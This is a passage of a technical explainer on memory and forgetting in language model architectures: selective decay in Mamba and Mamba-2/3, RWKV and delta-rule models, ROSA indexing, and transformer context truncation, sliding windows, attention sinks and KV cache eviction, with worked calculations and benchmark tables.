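Because $A$ is negative, a large $\Delta_t$ drives the factor $e^{\Delta_t A}$ towards 0 and gives the new token a large weight, while a small $\Delta_t$ keeps the factor near 1 and gives the token almost no weight. Gu and Dao describe a large step as the system spending longer on the current input. They expect the gate to skip fillers such as "um" and to reset the state between documents. They kept $A$ the same for every token because it affects fading only through its product with $\Delta$, and guessed that making it depend on the token would change little. Lahoti and colleagues later tried this in Mamba-3 and found similar performance.

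In its simplest case the selection gate is an ordinary recurrent gate. Suppose that $N = 1$, $A = -1$ and $B = 1$, and that the input holds steady during each step. Solving the equation over the step gives the token a weight of $1 - e^{-\Delta_t}$. Since $\Delta_t = \ln(1 + e^z)$, the retention factor is

$$e^{-\Delta_t} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{z}} = 1 - \sigma(z)$$

and the update becomes $s_t = (1 - g_t)\,s_{t-1} + g_t x_t$ with $g_t = \sigma(z)$. This is the tied gate of the GRU, and the same form that Tallec and Ollivier derived from changes of speed. The numbers carry over too. A retention factor of 0.999 needs $z = -6.9$, the mirror image of the LSTM bias of 6.9 that gives a memory of 1,000 steps.

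The Mamba code that Gu and Dao released departs slightly from this, as Lahoti and colleagues point out. It gives the token a weight of $\Delta_t$, as in step 3, instead of $1 - e^{-\Delta_t}$. The two are nearly equal for small steps, but at $\Delta = 3$ the code uses a weight of 3 where the exact solution gives 0.95. The state still can't grow the way an LSTM cell can when its forget and input gates are both open. If $A = -1$, $B = 1$ and the input stays at 1, the state settles at $\Delta/(1 - e^{-\Delta})$, which is close to 1 for small $\Delta$ and about 3.2 for $\Delta = 3$.

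### A clock that the text drives

The exponential form makes the retained fraction easy to calculate. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so for a component with decay rate $|A|$

$$R(i,t) = \prod_{k=i+1}^{t} e^{-|A|\Delta_k} = \exp\left(-|A| \sum_{k=i+1}^{t} \Delta_k\right)$$

The sum of $\Delta$ corresponds to elapsed time in *How to Train Your HiPPO*, except that here each token determines how much time passes. The number and order of the tokens affect decay only through this sum.

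If $|A| = 1$ and each of 1,000 filler tokens has $\Delta = 0.001$, their total $\Delta$ is 1 and 37 per cent of an earlier token's trace remains. A single token with $\Delta = 3$ leaves 5 per cent, so it causes more forgetting than all the filler tokens together. Components with higher decay rates lose more over the same text. Mamba initializes the rates within each channel to 1, 2, 3 and so on, and a component with rate 2 keeps the square of the fraction that a component with rate 1 keeps.

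| Text read since the token | Clock | Left at rate 1 | Left at rate 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 fillers, Δ = 0.001 each | 1 | 37% | 14% |
| One token, Δ = 3 | 3 | 5% | 0.2% |
| Both | 4 | 1.8% | 0.03% |
| 1,000 fillers, Δ = 0.01 each | 10 | 0.005% | practically 0 |

The first and last rows differ only in the fillers' step size, but a step size of 0.001 leaves a usable trace and 0.01 leaves practically nothing. The softplus function never returns exactly 0, so every token makes the state decay at least slightly.

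Horbatko (2026), in *Sessa*, derives the condition for long memory from the same sum: $\Delta$ must stay near 0 for every token between the fact and the question. If $\Delta$ averages at least some fixed $c > 0$ over that interval, the fact's trace is at most $e^{-|A|cn}$ after $n$ tokens, so forgetting is exponential in distance, as in S4. Mamba's gate therefore makes long memory possible, but whether the model remembers a fact in a given text depends on the $\Delta$ values the trained layer assigns to the tokens in between.

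There is some evidence that forgetting in trained Mamba layers depends on the input. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) reports that repeated or periodic input can shift $\Delta$ and speed up forgetting. *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025) trained a second network to reconstruct the input from Mamba's state and compared which tokens it failed to recover. The losses were substantially greater for mathematical tokens, names of organisations and non-standard dialects of English. This method cannot distinguish tokens that the layers wrote weakly from tokens that faded afterwards.

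### Fading and writing together

An LSTM cell can store a new fact without fading the old ones, because its forget and input gates are separate. In Mamba, one number controls both forgetting and writing, so when the layer writes a token strongly, it also erases older information.

Suppose a text contains ten facts, and a component with $|A| = 1$ stores each with $\Delta = 1$. Storing the last nine multiplies the first fact's trace by $e^{-9}$, which leaves about 0.01 per cent of it. The layer can partly avoid this loss because $B_t$ also depends on the token and scales the write without affecting the fading. With $\Delta = 0.01$ and a $B_t$ a hundred times larger, each fact would be stored at the same strength, and 91 per cent of the first would survive. The layer can also spread facts over channels, because each channel has its own $\Delta$. How far training finds these solutions is an empirical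 question.

Mamba's gate also differs from an LSTM's in that it depends only on the token's representation as it enters the layer, not on the state. In *HiPPO*, Gu and colleagues had noted that choosing the step size from both the input and the state turns their simplest memory into a gated recurrent network. Mamba dropped the dependence on the state, which made training faster.

The gain comes from the algebra of the update. If the gates do not need the state, a computer can calculate all of them for a whole text at once. Two successive updates then merge into one of the same form:

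$$a_2(a_1 s + w_1) + w_2 = (a_2 a_1)\,s + (a_2 w_1 + w_2)$$

The computer can merge neighbouring pairs of tokens in parallel, then pairs of pairs, and so on. This is called a parallel scan. An LSTM has to finish step 1 before it can compute the gates for step 2.

A gate can take context into account only if lower layers have already mixed it into the token's representation. Yarden and colleagues found that in retrieval, this information often arrives too late for the layers that need it.

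### One factor per head in Mamba-2

Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, simplified this machinery to make it faster, and called the result Mamba-2. In Mamba, each channel has $N$ decay rates. Mamba-2 groups the channels into heads of 64 or 128 and gives each head a single retention factor per token, which multiplies the head's entire state matrix. As Chen and colleagues write it out for one head,

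$$a_t = \exp(-\Delta_t\, e^{A}), \qquad \Delta_t = \ln\left(1 + e^{\,u_t W + b}\right)$$

where $u_t$ is the token's vector, $W$ and $b$ are learned, and $A$ is now a single learned number whose exponential is the decay rate.

With one factor for the whole head, the layer's output becomes a form of attention:

$$y_t = \sum_{i \le t} R(i,t)\,(C_t \cdot B_i)\,\Delta_i\, x_i$$

Here $C_t$ acts as the query, $B_i$ as the key and $x_i$ as the value. Unlike a transformer, Mamba-2 has no softmax, the step that makes the weights add up to 1, and it multiplies each match by the retained fraction. Dao and Gu see this factor as a data-dependent replacement for the position information that transformers add to their tokens. Two tokens count as far apart if the text between them has moved the clock a long way.

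Dao and Gu concede that the change makes the layer slightly less expressive. A Mamba channel can keep both fast-decaying and slow-decaying traces of the same token, but everything in a Mamba-2 head decays at the same rate, so different time scales require different heads. In exchange, training runs two to eight times as fast, and the state can be eight times as large or more with little slowdown.

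Some trained heads hardly forget at all. Chen and colleagues measured how much of the first token's trace remained in eight heads of one layer of a Mamba-2 model trained on sequences of about 8,000 tokens. In three of the heads, more than 99.7 per cent remained at the end of that length. But slower decay does not by itself make old text useful. In *Mamba with Hierarchical Memory*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) built a test version of Mamba-2 that suppresses decay. It predicted text better than LongMamba, another variant for long inputs, but scored 9.6 against LongMamba's 13.7 on a benchmark of long-document tasks. They attribute the lower score to the state's fixed size, which limits the model even without decay.

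### Rotation in Mamba-3

S4 used complex numbers in its state, but Mamba and Mamba-2 dropped them because real numbers seemed to work as well for text. This limited how the models could update the old state, since a retention factor between 0 and 1 can only shrink it. Lahoti and colleagues illustrate the limitation with parity, the task of telling whether a sequence of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. One way to solve it is to flip the sign of the state at each 1, which a positive factor cannot do.

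Mamba-3 brings complex numbers back. In terms of ordinary numbers, each complex entry is a pair, and the update multiplies the pair by

$$e^{\Delta_t A_t} \begin{pmatrix} \cos\phi_t & -\sin\phi_t \\ \sin\phi_t & \cos\phi_t \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \phi_t = \Delta_t \theta_t$$

The first factor is the same decay as before. The matrix rotates the pair by an angle $\phi_t$ that depends on the token, without changing its length. To track parity, the layer only has to rotate the pair by 180 degrees at each 1 and leave it in place at each 0, so the state can record the answer with almost no decay. Rotation thus lets a layer revise a trace without losing it, and the formula for the retained fraction does not change.

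Lahoti and colleagues prove that the update is equivalent to one that leaves the state unrotated and instead rotates each key and query by the total angle accumulated so far. Two tokens with the same key can therefore be stored in different directions if the state has rotated between them, which gives the model another way to keep them from interfering.

A second change concerns the writing of tokens. Mamba-3 splits each write in two:

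$$s_t = a_t\left(s_{t-1} + (1 - \lambda_t)\,\Delta_t\, m_{t-1}\right) + \lambda_t\,\Delta_t\, m_t$$

where $m_t = B_t x_t$ is the material from token $t$, $a_t = e^{\Delta_t A_t}$ is the retention factor, and $\lambda_t$ is a number between 0 and 1 computed from the token. (The rotation is left out here.) With $\lambda_t = 1$ this is Mamba-2. With a smaller value, the layer writes part of the previous token once more, at a strength that the current token's gate determines. How firmly a token enters the state then depends partly on the token after it. An optional third change lets each token write several keys and values at once into a state of the same size. With that option, a model with state size 64 predicted text as well as a Mamba-2 model with state size 128.

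Lahoti and colleagues isolated the effect of rotation with artificial tasks, training models on short sequences and testing them on longer ones. On a scale where guessing earns about 0, Mamba-3 scored 100 on parity and 88 on arithmetic with brackets. Without the rotation it scored 2 and 1, and Mamba-2 scored 1 on both.

The evidence on recall of earlier text is less clear, because the models compared differ in several respects. Lahoti and colleagues trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on sequences of 2,048 tokens and tested whether they could find a planted fact in 4,096 tokens. On the easiest version, Mamba-2 succeeded in 62 per cent of cases and Mamba-3 in 88 per cent. A transformer of the same size scored 0, possibly because its position encoding broke down beyond the training length. The transformer did better on some realistic tasks within the training length. On FDA, a test of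 extracting information from documents, it scored 58 per cent, while Mamba-2 scored 24 and Mamba-3 scored 23.

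## Decay and overwriting in RWKV and gated delta-rule models

RWKV is an open-source family of recurrent language models that Bo Peng began in 2021. According to the project's own history, the letters stand for receptance (which acts as a query), weight (the decay), key and value. Between versions 4 and 6, the decay rates went from being fixed after training to depending on the text, the same change that state-space models made between S4 and Mamba. Version 7 added the ability to erase what the state holds under one key while leaving the rest largely intact.

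### Fixed decay in RWKV-4

RWKV-4 (2023) keeps two running sums for every channel of a layer:

$$n_t = a \odot n_{t-1} + e^{k_t} \odot v_t, \qquad d_t = a \odot d_{t-1} + e^{k_t}$$

The layer computes the ratio $n_t/d_t$, giving the current token a separately learned weight, and passes the result through a gate. The ratio is a weighted average of past values, in which a token $n$ steps back has weight $e^{k}a^{n}$. The key $k_t$ therefore sets a token's importance and isn't used for lookup. Training sets one retention factor $a$ per channel, so some channels fade quickly and others slowly, but these rates don't depend on the input text.

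The text can change only how strongly each token is written. Suppose $a$ is 0.99 and the input is a long run of ordinary tokens with a key of 0, whose weights add up to about 100. A token with a key of 5 then enters with a weight of $e^5 \approx 148$, which is 60 per cent of the average. Its share falls to 35 per cent after 100 more ordinary tokens and to 1 per cent after 500. A strong write therefore delays forgetting by a fixed number of steps but cannot stop it.

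### A key-value table in one matrix

RWKV-5 replaced these sums with a matrix, in the manner of linear attention, which drops the softmax and uses the plain match $k_i \cdot q_t$ as the weight. The layer can then regroup the sum over past tokens:

$$o_t = \sum_{i \le t} v_i\,(k_i \cdot q_t) = \Big(\sum_{i \le t} v_i k_i^\top\Big)\, q_t = S_t\, q_t$$

The bracket does not contain the query, so the model can add each token's product $v_i k_i^\top$ to one matrix $S_t$ and discard the key and value. For example, if the keys are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ and each value is a single number, storing 5 under the first key and 7 under the second gives the matrix $[5 \;\; 7]$. Multiplying this matrix by either key returns the value stored under that key.

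In *Linear Attention Architectures*, Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues (2026) explain that linear attention gives up softmax's ability to concentrate nearly all the weight on one token. Linear attention also has no decay, so every old entry stays in the matrix and interference between overlapping keys grows as the text gets longer.

Peng, Goldstein and colleagues (2024), in *Eagle and Finch*, introduced RWKV-5 and RWKV-6 together. Both split a layer into heads of 64 channels, and each head holds a matrix of 64 by 64 numbers. RWKV-5 fades each column at its own fixed rate:

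$$S_t = S_{t-1}\,\mathrm{Diag}(a) + v_t k_t^\top$$

According to the RWKV project, the state grew from 5 to 66 numbers per channel in each layer. For a layer with 2,048 channels, that is an increase from about 10,000 numbers to 135,000.

RWKV-6 keeps the formula but computes the factors from the text, as $a_t = \exp(-e^{d_t})$, where the vector $d_t$ depends on a mixture of the current and previous tokens. A factor of 0.999 requires $d_t = -6.9$, the same value as in Mamba's gate. An RWKV-6 head has 64 factors, compared with one in a Mamba-2 head, so a token can clear some columns and leave others almost unchanged.

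Neither RWKV-5 nor RWKV-6 ties the size of a write to the amount of decay, so state entries can grow very large, as an LSTM cell's value can. *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports entries in the thousands for both versions, in models with 1.5 billion parameters processing books. An experimental variant, RWKV-6c, prevented this by multiplying each key by one minus the retention factor before writing it, much as the GRU ties its two gates.

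### Why decay is blunt

Decay with a single rate also cannot replace one stored value without shrinking the others. Suppose the matrix holds $[5 \;\; 7]$ and a new token writes 2 under key 1, perhaps because a character in a story has moved house. The state should now hold 2 and 7. Simple addition gives 7 and 7. A retention factor of 0.5 followed by addition gives 4.5 and 3.5, which is wrong under both keys. Only a factor of 0 removes the old 5 completely, and it removes the 7 as well. Separate factors for each column help only if every key has its own column, but keys in a trained model spread over many columns.

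The delta rule removes only what conflicts with the new entry. DeltaNet (2021) was the first model to apply it to this kind of state, though the rule itself dates from work on adaptive circuits in 1960:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top$$

The product $S_{t-1}k_t$ is the value the state returns for the new key before the update. The bracket is the new value minus this returned value, and $\beta_t$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the difference to write. In the example, the state returns 5 and the difference is −3, so with $\beta_t = 1$ the model adds −3 under key 1, which gives 2 and 7.

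| Update | Key 1 | Key 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Old state | 5 | 7 |
| Addition only | 7 | 7 |
| Decay of 0.5, then addition | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Decay of 0, then addition | 2 | 0 |
| Delta rule | 2 | 7 |
| Decay of 0.9, then delta rule | 2 | 6.3 |

The same update is one step of gradient descent. Treat the matrix as a small model that should return $v_t$ when given $k_t$, and measure its error by

$$L(S) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert S k_t - v_t \rVert^2, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial S} = (S k_t - v_t)\,k_t^\top$$

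Moving $S$ against this slope with a learning rate of $\beta_t$ gives exactly the delta rule. In the example, the error falls from 4.5 to 0 in one step. Each token thus provides one training example for the state. Peng, Zhang and colleagues compare the decay in such models to weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights slightly at each training step.

If keys have length 1, querying the updated state with the new key returns $(1-\beta_t)$ times the old value plus $\beta_t$ times the new one. This works like the GRU's tied gate, except that it acts only along the direction of one key. In DeltaNet, an entry therefore weakens only when later tokens use overlapping keys. If all later keys are orthogonal to its own, it keeps its full strength however many tokens pass.

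Keys often overlap, however. Suppose the token in the example writes 2 under the key $(0.6, 0.8)$. The state returns 8.6 for this key, so the correction is −6.6, and the matrix becomes $[1.04 \;\; 1.72]$. It now returns 2 for the new key, but the 5 and the 7 are both gone. If keys of 128 numbers pointed in random directions, each write at full strength would remove on average a 128th of every older trace, and half of a trace would be gone after about 88 writes. Tokens with a small $\beta_t$ do little damage, so a trained model can preserve its entries by writing rarely.

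### Putting decay back

Cerruti and colleagues point out that DeltaNet can correct single entries but cannot clear a stale state all at once. Gated DeltaNet therefore combines the two mechanisms. *SWGDN* (2026) gives the update in two stages:

$$F_t = a_t S_{t-1}, \qquad S_t = F_t + \beta_t\,(v_t - F_t k_t)\,k_t^\top$$

The model first multiplies the head's whole state by a single factor $a_t$, which gives the faded state $F_t$, and then applies the delta rule to $F_t$. With $a_t = 0.9$, the two entries in the example become 4.5 and 6.3 after the first stage, and 2 and 6.3 after the second. The entry under key 2 shrinks by a tenth even though the token did not write to that key.

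Kimi Delta Attention replaces the single factor with one for each channel of the key, so that $F_t = S_{t-1}\mathrm{Diag}(a_t)$. In both designs, $\beta_t$ still controls both erasing and writing. Gated DeltaNet-2 separates them, with one set of gates for erasing and another for writing. Finer gates slow training, and in the comparison by Cerruti and colleagues, models built entirely from Gated DeltaNet layers trained fastest.

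*Integral DeltaNet* (Oh, Yun and colleagues, 2026) trained all of these designs under the same conditions, with 1.3 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens of text and a training length of 4,096 tokens. The table gives their average accuracy on six tasks of extracting facts from documents and answering questions. It also gives their accuracy at finding a number planted in either repetitive filler or natural text about 8,000 tokens long, twice the training length.

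| Model | Decay | Targeted removal | Document tasks | Number in repetitive filler | Number in natural text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | one factor per head | none | 28.6% | 21.4% | 23.8% |
| DeltaNet | none | yes | 32.8% | 100% | 47.6% |
| Gated DeltaNet | one factor per head | yes | 34.7% | 63.6% | 28.0% |
| Kimi Delta Attention | one per channel | yes | 35.4% | 78.4% | 32.8% |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | one per channel | yes, with separate write gates | 32.3% | 97.8% | 30.8% |
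| Transformer | none | none | 45.6% | 0% | 0% |

Mamba-2, the only recurrent model here without targeted removal, scored lowest among the recurrent models in every column. The effect of decay is less consistent. Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention both beat DeltaNet on the document tasks, but DeltaNet, which has no decay, found the number most often at twice the training length. This is consistent with the formulas, since gates trained on 4,096 tokens have not been trained to preserve anything for 8,000. Gated DeltaNet-2 has the most flexible gates but still scored below Kimi Delta Attention on the document tasks. The transformer's score collapsed beyond its training length, as in the Mamba-3 tests, but it had a clear lead on the document tasks.

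### RWKV-7

RWKV-7 also combines decay with targeted removal, in a looser form:

$$S_t = S_{t-1}\left(\mathrm{Diag}(a_t) - \kappa_t\,(\beta_t \odot \kappa_t)^\top\right) + v_t \tilde k_t^\top$$

Here $\beta_t$ is a vector, so removal strength can vary by channel. The model removes under one version of the key, $\kappa_t$, which always has length 1, and writes under another, $\tilde k_t$. A learned parameter controls how closely the size of the write follows the size of the removal.

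Gated DeltaNet computes its correction from the faded state, whereas RWKV-7 computes the removal from the state before fading, so their results differ in the example. With a retention factor of 0.9 and a removal strength of 1, RWKV-7 multiplies the old 5 under key 1 by $0.9 - 1 = -0.1$ and then adds 2, which gives 1.5. The value under key 2 becomes 6.3. With a removal strength of 0.9, the value under key 1 would be exactly 2. The formula doesn't force the removal strength to equal the retention factor, so the model has to learn this in training.

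The decay itself has a floor. RWKV-7 computes each factor as

$$a_t = \exp\left(-e^{-0.5}\,\sigma(d_t)\right)$$

Since the sigmoid is between 0 and 1, the factor is between $\exp(-e^{-0.5}) = 0.545$ and 1, so decay can remove at most 45.5 per cent of a column at one token. Peng, Zhang and colleagues chose this limit to keep training stable and to make fast code numerically reliable, and they hope to loosen it. The limit also bounds the overshoot in the example. When the keys line up with single channels, the multiplier on an old value is $a_t - \beta_t$, which cannot fall below −0.455 because $a_t$ is above 0.545 and $\beta_t$ is below 1. More generally, they prove that a single update never multiplies any component of the state by a number outside the range from −1 to 1. Their proof that the effect stays bounded over many updates requires a constant $\beta_t$. In the trained models $\beta_t$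 varies, but they saw no instability in practice.

The floor limits how quickly RWKV-7 can forget. An LSTM or RWKV-6 can empty a cell or column at a single token, while RWKV-7 needs eight tokens of maximum decay to bring a trace below 1 per cent. Targeted removal is faster but works along only one key per token. The floor makes no practical difference to long memory, because a decay factor of 0.999 needs $d_t = -6.4$, much the same as before.

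Peng, Zhang and colleagues tested their design choices by training small versions of the model, each with one feature simplified. They trained these 6-layer models on 1.6 billion tokens in sequences of 512. A lower loss means the model predicts the next token better.

| Version | Training loss | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Full RWKV-7 | 2.834 | 2.541 |
| One decay factor per head | 2.873 | 2.609 |
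| One removal strength per head | 2.843 | 2.591 |
| No extra weight on the current token | 2.841 | 2.588 |
| Same key for removal and writing | 2.840 | 2.560 |

Replacing the 64 decay factors with one did the most damage. It raised validation loss by 0.068, which means that the model gave the correct token about 7 per cent less probability on average. Separate keys for removal and writing mattered least. The sequences were only 512 tokens long, which makes this a weak test of long memory. Every version kept the delta rule and the floor on decay, so the experiment does not measure what either contributes. The closest comparison is between RWKV-6 and RWKV-7 models of about 170 million parameters, trained on the same text. Average accuracy on standard benchmarks rose from 49.2 to 49.8 per cent, but the newer model differs in other ways too.

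The change in the state was much larger. Entries in RWKV-7's state matrices stayed around 1 in size over 8,192 tokens, while those in older versions reached thousands. The formula does not guarantee this, because RWKV-7 can still write more than it removes. Peng, Zhang and colleagues also estimated how many independent directions each matrix uses. The estimate was lower for RWKV-7 than for its predecessors on texts longer than 32 tokens, although RWKV-7 does better on tasks that need memory. They suggest that RWKV-7 stores information more compactly, but they did not test this.

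RWKV-7 can also lose a token even over a short span. In LAMBADA, a test that asks for the last word of a passage, Peng, Zhang and colleagues found 142 questions whose answer is the first word of the passage and appears nowhere else in it. The smallest model answered 9.2 per cent of them correctly, and 36.6 per cent when a marker that normally separates documents came before the passage. The intervening text was the same in both cases, so the problem probably lies in how the model writes the first token into an empty state rather than in later decay.

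### What overwriting loses

Targeted removal can still destroy information that a later question needs. Oh and colleagues construct a case with three keys in two dimensions, where the first key is the sum of the other two. The correct answer is No under the first key and Yes under the others. Linear attention without decay gets two of the three wrong, because the No is stored as a longer vector and interferes with the other readings. Mamba-2, DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet can correct both, but then lose the first answer, whatever their gate settings. This happens because reading is linear, so the value under the first key always equals the sum of the values under the other two. If both of those favour Yes, their sum does too.

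The example depends on this deliberate relationship between the keys, as Oh and colleagues acknowledge, and a real head with 64 or 128 dimensions has more room. Still, it isolates a loss that better gates cannot prevent. Their remedy is a second matrix, which holds a running average of the first:

$$X_t = S_t\,\mathrm{Diag}(\lambda_t) + X_{t-1}\,\mathrm{Diag}(1-\lambda_t)$$

With a small $\lambda_t$, the average changes slowly and still contains traces of entries that the main state has overwritten. A gate that depends on the current token sets how much to read from each matrix. In the constructed case, this recovers all three answers.

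Adding the second matrix to Kimi Delta Attention raised accuracy on the document tasks from 35.4 to 37.3 per cent, and on the planted number in repetitive filler from 78.4 to 92.4 per cent. With Gated DeltaNet-2, accuracy on the document tasks rose from 32.3 to 34.5 per cent, but accuracy on the planted number fell from 97.8 to 85.8 per cent. Some of the gain may come from having two matrices instead of one. The slow matrix also fades, so it only delays the loss of overwritten entries. The second matrix increased the time to produce a token from 3.3 to 4.6 milliseconds.

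### Changing entries without erasing them

A model can also update its state without losing information by rotating it, as Mamba-3 does. In *Complex KDA*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) show that Kimi Delta Attention can do the same with only wider ranges for its existing gates, from −1 to 1 for the decay factors and from 0 to 2 for $\beta_t$.

A factor of −1 flips the sign of a channel. With $\beta_t = 2$, the delta rule subtracts the old content along the key twice, which also flips its sign. Each flip is a reflection, and two reflections in different directions make a rotation. For example, take the matrix $[5 \;\; 7]$, factors of −1 and 1, and a key of $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. Applying the factors gives $[-5 \;\; 7]$, and the delta rule then gives $[-7 \;\; 5]$. Three more such updates restore the original matrix, so no information is lost. Such a rotation is impossible with the usual ranges,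 because positive factors and a $\beta_t$ of at most 1 can only shrink the state in some directions and keep it unchanged in others.

Siems and colleagues tested this on tasks like the shell game, where a model must follow objects as they swap places. They trained single-layer models on sequences of up to 32 steps and tested them on longer ones. With three objects, the model handled much longer sequences when both ranges were widened, but accuracy stayed near 0.2 on a scale from 0 (guessing) to 1 when only one was. With four objects, the wider ranges also improved accuracy, though it declined on long sequences. Models with ordinary random starting weights failed to learn one harder task, even though a single layer can represent its solution.

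Complex KDA showed no such gain on ordinary text. At 1.3 billion parameters, its average accuracy on common-sense benchmarks was 54.06 per cent, against 54.09 for Kimi Delta Attention. On three tests of extracting facts from a given text, it was slightly ahead on two and slightly behind on one. The trained model used the new ranges, mostly in its first two layers, and kept 96 to 97 per cent of the original's training speed. It is still unknown what the rotations contribute to language modelling.

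### Exact matching with ROSA

All the designs so far keep the state at a fixed size. ROSA (RWKV Online Suffix Automaton), another of Bo Peng's methods, gives this up and keeps an exact, searchable index of the earlier text. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ROSA-Tuning*, describe how to add it to a trained model. In each layer it works as follows:

1. The layer computes query, key and value vectors for the token and reduces every entry to one bit, 1 if it is positive and 0 otherwise.
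2. It splits the bits into groups of four, so that each group yields a symbol from 0 to 15 at every token.
3. For each group, a suffix automaton (a compact index of every substring of a sequence) finds the longest run of recent query symbols that also occurred earlier among the key symbols.
4. The layer reads the value symbol at the position just after the most recent such match and adds it, through learned weights, to the model's internal vectors.

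If a text gives a password early on and later repeats the words that introduced it, the match ends just before the password, and the layer reads what came next. The match is equally good after 30 tokens or 30,000 because entries in the index don't fade. The tradeoff is that ROSA can't blend positions as attention does. It takes one position per group, and a position either matches or doesn't. The index also grows in proportion to the text, but it is stored in the computer's ordinary memory, which is much cheaper than GPU memory.

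Zheng and colleagues tested the method on a transformer, Qwen3-1.7B, whose attention they restricted to the latest 2,048 tokens. On six long-text tasks, the model with full attention scored 59.2 on average, the restricted model 29.4, and the restricted model with ROSA 57.1. The restricted model found a planted fact in 32,000 tokens in 6.2 per cent of cases, while the other two found it every time. The gap between ROSA and full attention was wider in summarising government reports, where no single earlier passage holds the answer and the scores were 26.2 and 31.1. The comparison with the restricted model is uneven because the version with ROSA had about 37 billion tokens of further training. The experiment did not include an RWKV model.

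## How transformer context is cut: windows, cache eviction and summaries

A transformer loses earlier text only when that text is cut from its context, usually to save memory. *IndexMem* (2026) puts the cache for a million tokens in a 70-billion-parameter model at about 320 GB, far more than most AI chips can hold.

### The hard cut

Commercial context windows are now very large. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists one million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000 tokens, with up to 922,000 for input and 128,000 for the reply. A program that works on a task for days, reading files and web pages, can still fill such a window.

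By default, OpenAI's API returns an error when a request is too long for the context window. If the developer chooses automatic truncation, the system drops items from the beginning of the conversation until the rest fits. According to Anthropic, Claude models since Sonnet 3.7 return an error instead of truncating silently, and those since version 4.5 can also start a reply and stop when the window is full. Silent truncation is harder to detect than an error because the remaining text may not show that anything came before it. The dropped items often include the user's original instructions.

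Cutting the text and cutting the cache have different effects. If the software drops the oldest 4,000 tokens and has the model process the rest from scratch, the model computes every key and value without them, so nothing of them remains. If the software deletes those tokens' entries from a running cache, the other entries don't change, and the model computed them while the old tokens were still visible. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Gating Mechanism of KV Cache Eviction* that each layer mixes preceding context into a token's vector, so later entries carry some information from earlier tokens.

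### Sliding windows and the reach of many layers

Sliding-window attention builds the cut into every layer, with a window of $W$ tokens that includes the current one. Information can still travel further than one window, because the layers work in sequence. Take a window of 4 and follow what reaches token 10:

1. In the first layer, token 10 attends to tokens 7 to 10. Token 7 has meanwhile attended to tokens 4 to 7.
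2. In the second layer, token 10 attends to the first layer's output for token 7, which already contains something from token 4.
3. In the third layer, token 10 attends to the second layer's output for token 7, which contains something from token 1.

Each layer adds $W-1$ steps, so $L$ layers reach back $L(W-1)$ steps. With a window of 4,096 and 32 layers, that is 131,040 tokens.

The practical reach of a sliding window is much shorter than the theoretical one. Information from the most distant token can arrive by only one path, on which every layer attends to the oldest entry in its window. If attention were spread evenly, each hop would carry a weight of 1/4,096, and 32 hops would leave about $10^{-116}$. Trained attention is far from even, but the tokens in between must still pick up the information and pass it on before a later token needs it. A recurrent state has the same difficulty.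 Gu, Yang and colleagues note that isolated facts such as passwords may exist only in their original entries, so a sliding window can preserve the gist of a long text while losing its details.

### Why deleting the first tokens breaks a model

The simplest way to run an ordinary transformer on an endless text is to cache the latest tokens and delete the oldest. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao et al., 2023) found that this ruins many models' predictions as soon as the first tokens leave the cache. On a book of 65,000 tokens, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between) of 5,158 when the cache held the latest 1,024 tokens, and 5.40 when it held the first four tokens and the latest 1,020.

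The first four tokens of a book give little information about a page tens of thousands of tokens later. When Xiao and colleagues replaced them with line breaks, the perplexity was still only 5.60, so what mattered was their position.

Attention weights must add up to 1, so a head that has nothing useful to retrieve still has to put its weight somewhere. Every later token can attend to the first few, so training tends to put the spare weight on them, making them what Xiao and colleagues call an attention sink. If the sink holds a share $p$ of the weight, deleting it multiplies every other weight by $1/(1-p)$. With $p = 0.9$, a head that had been adding a faint mixture of irrelevant values now adds it at ten times the strength.

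The damage varied a great deal between models:

| Model | Cache size in tokens | Perplexity, latest tokens only | Perplexity, first four kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 4,096 | 3,360 | 9.6 |
| MPT-7B | 2,048 | 460 | 15.0 |
| Pythia-12B | 2,048 | 21.6 | 12.1 |
| Falcon-7B | 2,048 | 17.9 | 12.1 |

StreamingLLM keeps the first four tokens and a rolling window of recent ones. It numbers positions by their place in the cache instead of the text, so they never exceed the range used in training. With this method, several models ran stably through 4 million tokens.

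StreamingLLM stabilises a model but does not lengthen its memory. In one test, Xiao and colleagues fed Llama-2-70B a continuous stream of multiple-choice science questions. With StreamingLLM, it answered 91.4 per cent of the easier set correctly, compared with 91.3 per cent when it received each question separately and 0.1 per cent with a plain rolling cache. The questions did not depend on earlier text, and the model still could not use anything that had left the rolling window.

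### Choosing which entries to evict

Cache eviction generalises the idea by scoring every entry and deleting the lowest-scoring ones. According to *Reformulating KV Cache Eviction Problem for Long-Context LLM Inference* (2026), early methods such as H2O and Scissorhands rank entries by accumulated attention. Models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro use sparse attention to select entries for the current query, whereas eviction removes an entry for all later queries too. Past attention is a weak guide to which entries those later queries will need. In *ValueDiff*, Park, Choi and Lee (2026) compared rankings of tokens by attention and found that the top 256 overlapped by only about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

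Attention sinks have also become less common. Park, Choi and Lee measured the share of heads in which the first token receives more than 0.3 of the attention weight. It was 86 to 90 per cent in Llama 3 models and close to zero in Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with a learned sink built into each head.

Their own method looks at the values. Suppose that nothing is known about future queries, so that each of the $n$ entries is equally likely to matter, and the layer's output is the plain average $\bar v$. Deleting entry $j$ shifts that average by

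$$\frac{1}{n-1}\,\lVert v_j - \bar v \rVert$$

The safest entry to delete is therefore the one whose value is closest to the average. With the values 1, 1, 1 and 9, deleting a 1 moves the average from 3 to 3.67, and deleting the 9 moves it to 1.
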